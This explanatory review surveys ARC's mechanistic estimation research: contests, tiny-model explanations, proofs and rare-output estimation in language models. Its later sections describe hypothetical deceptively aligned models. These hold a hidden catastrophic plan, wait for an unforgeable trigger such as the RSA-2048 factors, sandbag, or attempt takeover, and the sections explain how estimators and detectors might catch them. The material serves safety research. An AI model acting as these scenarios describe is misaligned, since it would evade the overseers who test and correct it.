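For safety, ARC cares less about averages than about outputs too rare to appear in samples. Wu and colleagues studied such rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output then depends on how often the switches turn on, and some turn on extremely rarely.

With N samples, sampling does worse than answering zero once an event's probability falls below 1/N. The third-order method used about as much compute as 5,695 samples, so 1/N was about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities 100 times smaller than that, the method's relative error was still under 30%. Sampling would need more than 6 million samples to do as well, about 1,100 times as many. The method beat all the alternatives the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

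This is the paper's most relevant result for ARC's purposes, because the advantage over sampling grows as events get rarer. But these events suit the method. The input to each switch is a sum of many small random contributions, so it is nearly normal, and a few cumulants are enough to describe its tail. A dangerous behaviour in a trained model might require a specific combination of circumstances that low-order cumulants describe badly.

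### Training against an estimate

In principle, one can use cumulant propagation to train a network against a mechanistic estimate, as ARC's plan requires. Gradient descent only requires knowing how the estimate would change if each weight moved slightly, and one can calculate this for cumulant propagation.

Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The researchers used the two networks' weights to estimate the average difference between their outputs, rather than comparing outputs on sampled inputs, and trained the student to reduce it. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than one trained in the ordinary way with a similar number of operations per step.

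One possible reason, the paper suggests, is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation works poorly at low widths. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and others trained small models in a similar way in 2022, before ARC's experiment, using only means and covariances on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

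Training on such an estimate would be useful to ARC even if it were no faster than existing methods, because ARC mainly wants a loss that accounts for rare catastrophes. ARC expects the resulting models to generalise very differently. The distillation experiment did not test this, since it had no rare event for the student to avoid. The experiment shows only that such training can work.

### A public contest

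*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked contestants to write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of its neurons over normally distributed inputs. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. Before inviting outsiders to compete, ARC said that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, and that it was very confident they could be improved.

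AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the challenge and built software to count each program's operations. The score was the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, so a program could improve its rank by being more accurate or by using fewer operations. The multiplier had a minimum value, which stopped inaccurate programs from winning by using very few operations.

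AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times deeper than those in the contest's warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks four times wider and half as deep as those in Phase 1.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
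| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The ratio of layers to width (L/n) matters more for cumulant propagation. If the error grows like (L/n)^K, a third-order method should have about 500 times less error in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. The Phase 2 ratio is the same as in the paper's most prominent test, which used a network with four layers of width 256.

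Most of the prize money was for the best scores, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reserved $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic idea. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC said it preferred mechanistic methods to heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on unseen networks, so interim leaderboards cannot show who won. It was still running these tests for Phase 1 when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and one entrant wrote that the winners were due on 15 November. The leaderboards and write-ups give a fairly good idea of which methods were competitive, though the scores and explanations below are mostly entrants' own claims.

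### Sampling did best on deep networks

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Many of them replaced random inputs with a carefully chosen set. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same set of directions for every network, chosen to cover the 256-dimensional space very evenly. The entrant claimed a score 4.2 times better than the organisers' random-sampling reference.

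Such a program uses the weights only to run the network. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collected write-ups from many entrants and found that others made slightly more use of the weights. Several identified neurons that almost never fire and skipped them to save computation. A team called Puffi calculated the statistics of the first nine layers from the weights and used them to correct its sampled answer. The team reported that this reduced the error by 17.6%.

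Puffi also entered a program that did no sampling. The team reported that the program had 77% less error than the third-order method from ARC's paper, but nearly eight times as much as evenly spread sampling on the same networks. The first version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, described this whole family of methods as "closed as a competitor".

Part of the difficulty is that means and covariances leave out too much in a deep network. According to jamesrahenry's survey, one entrant gave a program the true means and second-order statistics at every layer, which no real contestant could know. Its final error was still about 8 × 10⁻⁷, slightly worse than the roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ of AIcrowd's random-sampling reference.

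Sampling with a fixed set of inputs may have reached its limit. Another entrant offered a proof that, for idealised wide networks, no fixed set of the same size could have an average error more than about 0.02% below that of the evenly spread sets, if every input has a positive weight. To do much better, a program would have to adapt to the particular network or give some inputs negative weights. The leading program after AIcrowd's final public rescoring had about a fifth of the error of the evenly spread sets, so its author may have found a way to do this. The author had not explained the method publicly by mid-August.

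The top scores on the public leaderboard were also suspect. The rescoring removed two entries with scores that no published method could account for. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same amount of computing on each of the 50 private networks but varying amounts on the 50 public ones, and asked whether contestants were allowed to overfit to the public set.

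The survey also includes a direct test of how the comparison depends on network shape. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with random sampling at five widths and seven depths, giving both the same number of operations. At width 64, sampling began to outperform the analytic method before 24 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method was still competitive at around 48 layers. The Phase 1 shape was almost exactly where the two methods performed equally well.

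### Cumulants did well on wide ones

ARC and AIcrowd said that they chose the shape of the Phase 2 networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and the change worked. The most detailed account is *Everything we tried*, which 504aldo published in September while in about tenth place. By 504aldo's figures, ARC's example program for covariance propagation, used without changes, scored about three times better than pure sampling, and a third-order method scored about 200 times better than sampling.

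The third-order algorithm in ARC's paper would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo, whose code was all written by an AI model, rearranged the calculation to avoid repeated work and compressed the contributions from earlier layers. The program also approximated the fourth-order cumulants with a single number per layer, which roughly halved the error. The final version used a quarter of the budget.

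That last approximation is not obviously mechanistic. 504aldo fitted its constants on eight public networks and assumed that they would suit others. This is reasonable when every network comes from the same random process, but nobody could assume that constants fitted on eight harmless models would suit a deceptive one. Another entrant tried to confirm the underlying pattern and found that it weakened with depth. The two entrants had measured different quantities, and 504aldo corrected the description after the exchange.

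Some entrants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a weighted average of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling, with an error about 25% below the baseline. Sampling seems to help mainly when the analytic part is crude. 504aldo tried adding sampling to the third-order method and found it far too noisy to be useful.

The leaders in September had slightly less error than 504aldo and used about 15% of the budget. 504aldo did not know how they did this, but guessed that they represented the network's statistics differently. The strongest documented methods in Phase 1 used sampling, sometimes with corrections calculated from the weights. In Phase 2, a program that used only the weights came close to the top.

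The contest gives independent evidence that cumulant propagation can be very effective on wide, fairly shallow networks, and that outsiders can improve it quickly. It is weaker evidence for ARC's expectation that, in general, the best algorithms avoid sampling. That expectation did not hold among the methods people found for the deeper networks. ARC then changed the shape of the networks to one where its approach had a better chance. ARC had warned in advance that the shape would change and was open about the reason, but success in Phase 2 still would not be a new test of whether the approach works regardless of depth.

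### The base case of an induction

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which one proves a claim for the first case (the base case), then proves that if the claim holds for one case, it also holds for the next (the inductive step). In ARC's plan, the base case is a network before training, and each later case is the same network after one more step of gradient descent. ARC regards the result on wide random networks as part of the base case. For the inductive step, it hopes to update the estimator's advice after every training step, which it expects to be much harder.

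Success on random networks may not carry over to trained ones, because cumulant propagation depends on the randomness. In a wide random network, any link between particular neurons is weak, so an estimator can ignore most of the complicated links without much error. Training can create strong links, some of which may not appear in low-order statistics at all.

Suppose a and b are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and c is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would treat the three as independent and estimate a 1 in 8 chance that all of them are +1. The true chance is 1 in 4, because c must be +1 whenever a and b are. Tracking the third-order cumulant would capture this dependence, but a similar dependence among four coins would require a fourth-order cumulant, and so on.

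A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million possible groups of three and 175 million groups of four. A trained network might rely heavily on a few of them, but tracking every group of every size would take far too much computation. ARC suspects that the advice could identify which ones to track. Tests on random networks cannot check this, because the estimator for those networks needs no advice. They also cannot show whether an estimator would detect a model that conceals its aims, because random weights have not been selected to produce behavior that looks good.

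Even in the base case of random weights, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cannot yet match sampling on networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always matches sampling could still be true, because a better estimate may exist that nobody has found. But if the search keeps failing, learned structure cannot be the explanation, because these networks are untrained.

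A stronger version of the conjecture turned out to be false. ARC had hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by at least a small, steadily growing margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues found estimators that do this for several problems in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), including estimating the fraction of possible inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. They also report a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found in a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample doesn't refute the original conjecture, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. But for some computations, ARC can no longer expect the kind of advantage it found on wide random networks.

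A complete failure on random networks would have been much worse for ARC. All ordinary training runs start from random weights, so the induction would have had no base case. Presuming independence should also work best on random networks, so if an estimator could not match sampling on them, there would be little reason to expect it to do so after training had added structure.

So failure could have lowered confidence in the agenda much more than success could raise it. For example, suppose someone gave the agenda a 10% chance of working before seeing these tests. They also thought the method had a 95% chance of working on wide random networks if the agenda was sound, and a 70% chance if it was not. Success should then raise their estimate to about 13%, while failure would have cut it to about 2%.

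## Tests on trained networks

Training puts structure into a network's weights, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to find it. So far, people have had to work out most explanations of trained networks by hand, on very small models.

### A collection of tiny models

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks fall into four families, each trained on a different simple task. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a few numbers from each step to the next. ARC has spent by far the longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Large language models can do such tasks easily, so ARC considers fully understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

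By ARC's definition, explaining one of these networks means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC has described its work on three of them:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial, with no adequate estimate |

### Surprise accounting

ARC usually scores a mechanistic estimate by comparing its error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of compute. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes another method, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a coin flip has 1 bit of surprise and a 1 in 1,024 event has 10.

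Suppose a circuit with eight input bits returns 1 on all 256 possible inputs. If we expected each output to be a coin flip, the total surprise would be 256 bits. We then notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which returns 1 if either of its inputs is 1. If an AND gate was equally likely, this observation adds 1 bit to the total. An OR of two independent coin flips is 1 three-quarters of the time, so the surprise per output is now log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106 = 107 bits.

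Both of the gate's inputs come from the same wire, and one of them is inverted, so the gate calculates "x or not x", which is always 1. With 16 wires to choose from, specifying the shared wire takes 4 bits and specifying the inversion takes 1. The explanation is now 6 bits long in total and leaves no surprise in the behaviour. Listing the 256 outputs would have taken 256 bits and explained nothing.

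ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits. Nobody can count these bits exactly for gradient descent, but they cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. The total surprise also depends on which alternatives we consider. If the last gate could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, recognising it as an OR gate would add 4 bits of surprise instead of 1. ARC has acknowledged that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

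### A full explanation of ten parameters

The 10-parameter network has two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. ARC first rescales the neurons so that one receives each number unchanged and the other receives its negative. This doesn't change the network's answers. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). At the next step, each neuron subtracts a multiple of its own old value, adds a multiple of the other neuron's old value, and adds x₁ or −x₁.

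If all the multiples were exactly 1, the neurons would finally hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, they would hold 3 and 0 after the first step, then ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 after the second. Only the first neuron is active when x₁ is larger, and only the second when x₀ is larger, so the output layer can always pick the right position. ARC built this version by hand from its analysis, and it is 100% accurate.

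The trained network's multiples are slightly different. The difference between its two outputs is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. This difference should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The possible inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges with different values of a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, the same input is always larger, and comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to prove that the network answers correctly.

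The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁. The network can be right on both sides of that line only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two inputs are very nearly equal. For normally distributed inputs, this happens about once in 2π × 2,048 (roughly 13,000) cases, which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC's calculation took a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

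The explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four simple wedges accounts for 4, and the near-equality in the other two wedges accounts for 11 each. Almost no surprise remains in the behaviour. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make the coefficients in those two wedges nearly equal.

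This method is close to brute force because it checks the wedges one by one. In deeper networks, the number of such regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This approach was roughly as efficient as sampling, and the analysis led to a hand-built version of the model with 99.99% accuracy.

### What is missing at 432 parameters

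The network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers has 16 hidden neurons, too many for the same approach. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the newest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the two neurons would hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. At each step, neuron 2 adds the previous values of both neurons, which gives the largest number before the newest one.

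ARC identified three more neurons that build on these. Two of them subtract the newest number from the largest number that remains when one particular earlier number is left out. Such maxima are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives 9. Using this idea, ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

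But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 neurons ARC has not explained are densely connected, which makes them harder to study separately. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, and it has not calculated how their errors affect the network's answer. ARC therefore has a plausible explanation of part of the network's method, but cannot use it to derive the network's 95.3% accuracy.

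One reader of ARC's post found that the values of four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest one appeared. Another noticed that once you know which ReLUs are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. These accounts relied at least partly on patterns seen when running the network, which a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce from the weights.

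ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. With 10,000 runs, sampling would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, so a method that used the same amount of computing would need to be about that accurate. Because one good estimate could be luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many versions of the network and averaging the squared error over them.

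Christiano has said that explaining these models would be a huge milestone. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, he acknowledged that the group cannot yet explain even the simplest networks. He also doubts that any existing interpretability method can handle these models.

The analysis of the 432-parameter network used its finished weights, while ARC plans to identify structure during training, so its failure does not directly test the plan. But ARC has five more networks of the same design, and networks this small take very little compute to train, so researchers could repeat the training and record every step. If they still could not explain these networks, a lack of compute or of access to the training run would be an unlikely reason.

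### Proofs that use an explanation

ARC also funded research that holds explanations to a stricter standard. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove that the transformers reach at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should make the proof shorter or the guaranteed accuracy higher.

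"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy and takes around 2⁴⁷ operations. The researchers found that the models give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

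They used this to check far fewer cases. If a model is right on certain sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. By also reusing intermediate results, they cut the proof to about 2²⁵ operations, about 4 million times fewer than brute force, and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs of around 2²¹ operations used more of the explanation, but the best guaranteed only 70%, and others about 30%.

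Much of the loss came from small errors with no apparent structure. The researchers could approximate each of a model's weight matrices by a simple pattern, leaving a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. When they approximated several matrices separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

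For example, 10,000 errors that are each either +0.01 or −0.01 can add up to 100, but if their signs are independent, the total is typically about 1 in magnitude. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it also shows that the errors partly cancel, and there may be no short proof of that. A heuristic explanation can presume that the signs are independent and estimate a total of about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing proofs into heuristic guarantees of this type, which is also ARC's approach.

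The disadvantage of a heuristic estimate is that it can be wrong when the explanation behind it is wrong. If the 10,000 errors are linked in a way nobody noticed, the estimate could be much too optimistic. A proof remains valid even when it is based on a bad explanation, which only lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

Later work applied proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock face. The network's neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles whose widths and heights come from the weights. This insight let the researchers bound the network's error without running every neuron on every input.

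Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of such networks, one of which gave a guaranteed accuracy of zero for all 100. The paper's new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took, but gave no guarantee for roughly half of them.

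When the researchers examined the failures, they found many networks that did not work as the explanation described. Without attempting a proof, they might have believed they understood all 100. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a correct explanation can still yield a proof that is too pessimistic.

People had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically for language models. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activity in many layers as a combination of a few features at a time. The proof treats the features as acting separately, then bounds the error from their interactions.

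On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this error was too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers. The researchers then trained crosscoders to keep interactions small. In one layer, using only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the features easier to analyse separately, but it has not yet led to a proof for a complete language model.

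### Rare outputs of language models

In an earlier ARC experiment, Wu and Hilton tested whether presuming independence helps with trained language models (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024; published at ICLR 2025). They tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given random text of a certain kind, such as English words or Python code.

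"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen token.

Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for this bias. Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs. If we make the inputs that cause it 100,000 times more common, it will occur once in ten. Weighting each occurrence by 1/100,000 then recovers the original probability. Wu and Hilton tried one version that chooses each input token separately and another that takes combinations of tokens into account.

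Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that cause it. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's final internal activity on 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

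The researchers used a loss that is 0 for a correct estimate, about 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and about 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the average losses:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitted normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
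| Importance sampling, combined tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than the recombination method at every model size. The recombination method also lost much of its advantage over a constant guess as the models got deeper, while the better version of importance sampling did not. Giving the recombination method many more samples helped only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the problem was the presumption of independence.

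They remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that cause the output. For example, SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

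Matolcsi considers the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, though he added that these first experiments were not conclusive. That seems right. The recombination method also measures correlations by running the model, which ARC does not allow in a mechanistic estimate, so its failure is weak evidence about estimates worked out entirely from the weights.

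ARC has since concentrated on simpler problems. It has no result for trained language models comparable to its rare-event estimates on wide random networks.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same three transformers. Its method also works with a model's internal activity, but approaches the rare output in stages. It starts with typical activity, keeps the examples that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each stage kept half of the examples, 30 stages would reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

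Parulekar and Liu also changed the scoring. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their loss is undefined for an estimate of zero. This adjustment is impossible in practice because the true probabilities are unknown. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. Importance sampling's lead in 2024 may therefore have depended partly on the adjustment.

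When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method beat theirs because it tends to estimate too high. A developer might well prefer that bias when estimating the risk of a catastrophic failure. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased overall but produced some severe underestimates. They traced these to the distribution they had fitted to the model's activity, which did not describe extreme values well enough. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by deriving the distribution from the weights, but it cannot yet do so even for the 432-parameter network.

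## Would explanations make AI safer?

Even if ARC overcame these difficulties and could produce good mechanistic estimates for the largest language models, developers would still have to decide which quantity to estimate. ARC has proposed two uses: low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a result that looks good came about for the usual reason. Matolcsi wrote a critical post about each, and ARC recommends both posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

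### Training down the chance of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates low probability estimation with an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. The assistant's developers want it never to suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must not happen even once, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count.

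The developers first need a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if a suggested action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. ARC's default idea is to use a weaker AI that people trust and give it several advantages. It could spend far longer on each action than the assistant did, question the assistant about every part, run experiments to check the answers, and flag anything it did not understand.

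Such a detector would be too slow to check every action after release, and in an emergency there might be no safe alternative to an action it blocked. But the assistant and the detector together form one long calculation that outputs 0 or 1, and a mechanistic estimator could estimate how often it outputs 1.

A red team, whose job is to make the assistant fail, then looks for a range of inputs where this estimate is high. The range only needs to have some chance of producing an input that causes a failure, whereas ordinary adversarial training requires the red team to find a specific one. To create a range, the red team might add noise to ordinary project descriptions or have another AI rewrite them. The developers train the assistant to lower the estimate, the red team looks for a new range, and the process repeats.

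The estimate can be above zero even if nobody has ever seen a failure, as in Neyman's example of a failure that requires three rare conditions to coincide. Small risks matter because, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query a model billions of times a day.

ARC thinks rough estimates would be enough. The estimator only has to distinguish deceptively aligned models from harmless ones, and ARC expects the deceptive models to have far higher rates of catastrophe. A catastrophic action is complicated, so a harmless assistant would almost never take one by accident. A deceptively aligned assistant would take one deliberately whenever it judged that the moment was right, and it would sometimes mistake a test for such a moment.

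### Penalising behaviour that never appears in training

A network could have a weight, w, whose only effect is to control how often the model misbehaves in 2032. If every training example comes from an earlier year, changing w does not change an ordinary loss, so gradient descent on that loss will not adjust w.

Now suppose the developers add a mechanistic estimate of the model's failure rate to the loss, over a range of inputs of which 1% come from 2032. If the model misbehaves on a fraction q of the 2032 inputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × q. This number depends on w, so gradient descent will shift w to reduce it, even though no one has ever seen the model misbehave.

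Nobody would have to identify the model's motives. In Christiano's chess example from the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, the estimated chance of winning might be 90% in most positions and 20% in those where the program plays badly on purpose. Developers could look for changes to the network that raise the lower figure. They would also need an explanation of the opponent, because the chance of winning depends on both players.

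An estimate of how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong should likewise reveal a takeover attempt, unless the model can act in a way that investigators would miss. To cover that case, developers could ask what a large investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answering such questions would provide most of what alignment requires, though he calls it "far from bulletproof".

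The shutdown and investigation in that question are hypothetical, and the estimator calculates what they would reveal. This is an advantage over testing, since nobody could halt every AI system in the world each time a developer wanted to check one. But the estimator would need a description of the world good enough to predict the investigation's findings, which is far more than it needs for chess.

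### When the probabilities are too small

Matolcsi doubts that the estimates would mean much for real inputs. In one of his examples, a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occurred together, it would be 1 in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true chance depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

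ARC replies that an estimator only needs as much information about the prompts as the model has. If a model is waiting for a particular kind of prompt, it must have some expectation of receiving one, and the explanation should include that expectation. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he points out that it leaves out accidental misbehaviour. A model usually has no information about how often some odd prompt will trigger misbehaviour, so an estimator with only the model's information could not predict this either. He also writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what the standard meant.

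A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that nobody can produce in advance. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. People will presumably factor the number one day, and the model can check the factors by multiplying them. Until then, a red team can include them in a test only by luck, because a random prime of the right size has roughly a 1 in 10³⁰⁵ chance of being one of them.

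Even a perfect estimator would then put the chance of catastrophe at around 10⁻³⁰⁵. Any real estimator's errors would be vastly larger, so training against the estimate would not remove the model's plan. Hilton listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that concern him most. ARC acknowledges the problem and hopes to solve it by including in the estimate everything the model expects to encounter. If the model is confident that the factors will appear some day, the estimator should assign that event the same probability. Matolcsi answers that this requires extracting a belief that the model would conceal, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that ARC began with in 2021.

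His biggest worry is that the estimation is impossible. Suppose someone gives a chatbot ten random English words and wants to know the chance that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story can reach that ending in countless ways, and he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. In the rare-output experiments, ARC had trouble estimating the chance of even a single word.

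The chatbot question, which is about how often an accident happens, is harder than the one ARC most needs to answer, which is whether a model has a deliberate policy of causing harm. An estimator could be wrong about the threat by a factor of a million and still detect such a policy, provided that deliberate harm is common enough to stand out. That condition needs to be tested, and no experiment has yet compared the estimates for a deceptive model and a harmless one.

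Matolcsi is more hopeful about a modest version, in which developers try to reduce the estimate without treating it as a real probability. He thinks experiments with estimators much simpler than ARC's could be fairly useful as an improvement on adversarial training.

### Can developers trust the detector?

The catastrophe detector does not have to be very good. If a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million, and the detector detects one attempt in a million, it would fire on one input in a trillion. Sampling could not measure a rate that low, but a good estimator might, and training could reduce it.

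The detector has to meet two conditions. It must have some chance of recognising each kind of catastrophe. If the model can find a kind that the detector never recognises, it can plan that catastrophe and still get an estimate of zero. The detector must also give very few false alarms. Small changes to a picture can fool image classifiers, and some harmless actions might similarly confuse a catastrophe detector. If such actions triggered it on one input in a billion, false alarms would outnumber real ones in this example by a thousand to one.

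ARC does not know how to build a detector that meets both conditions. It has not made this a priority, because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying a catastrophe. It plans to improve the detector by using anomaly detection to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless. So the strongest form of low probability estimation also depends on anomaly detection working.

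### A diamond and a camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with an example in which several cameras watch a diamond in a vault and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. Before taking an action, developers want to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault or whether someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

Developers would begin with a large set of cases in which nobody tampered with anything. An algorithm would find an explanation for why the model predicts a steady picture of the diamond in these cases. Perhaps the model represents a solid object that keeps reflecting light in the same way. The algorithm would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction in a new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but no longer because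 one object stayed in place. The algorithm should flag this case, and the developers could then stop and investigate before anything irreversible happened.

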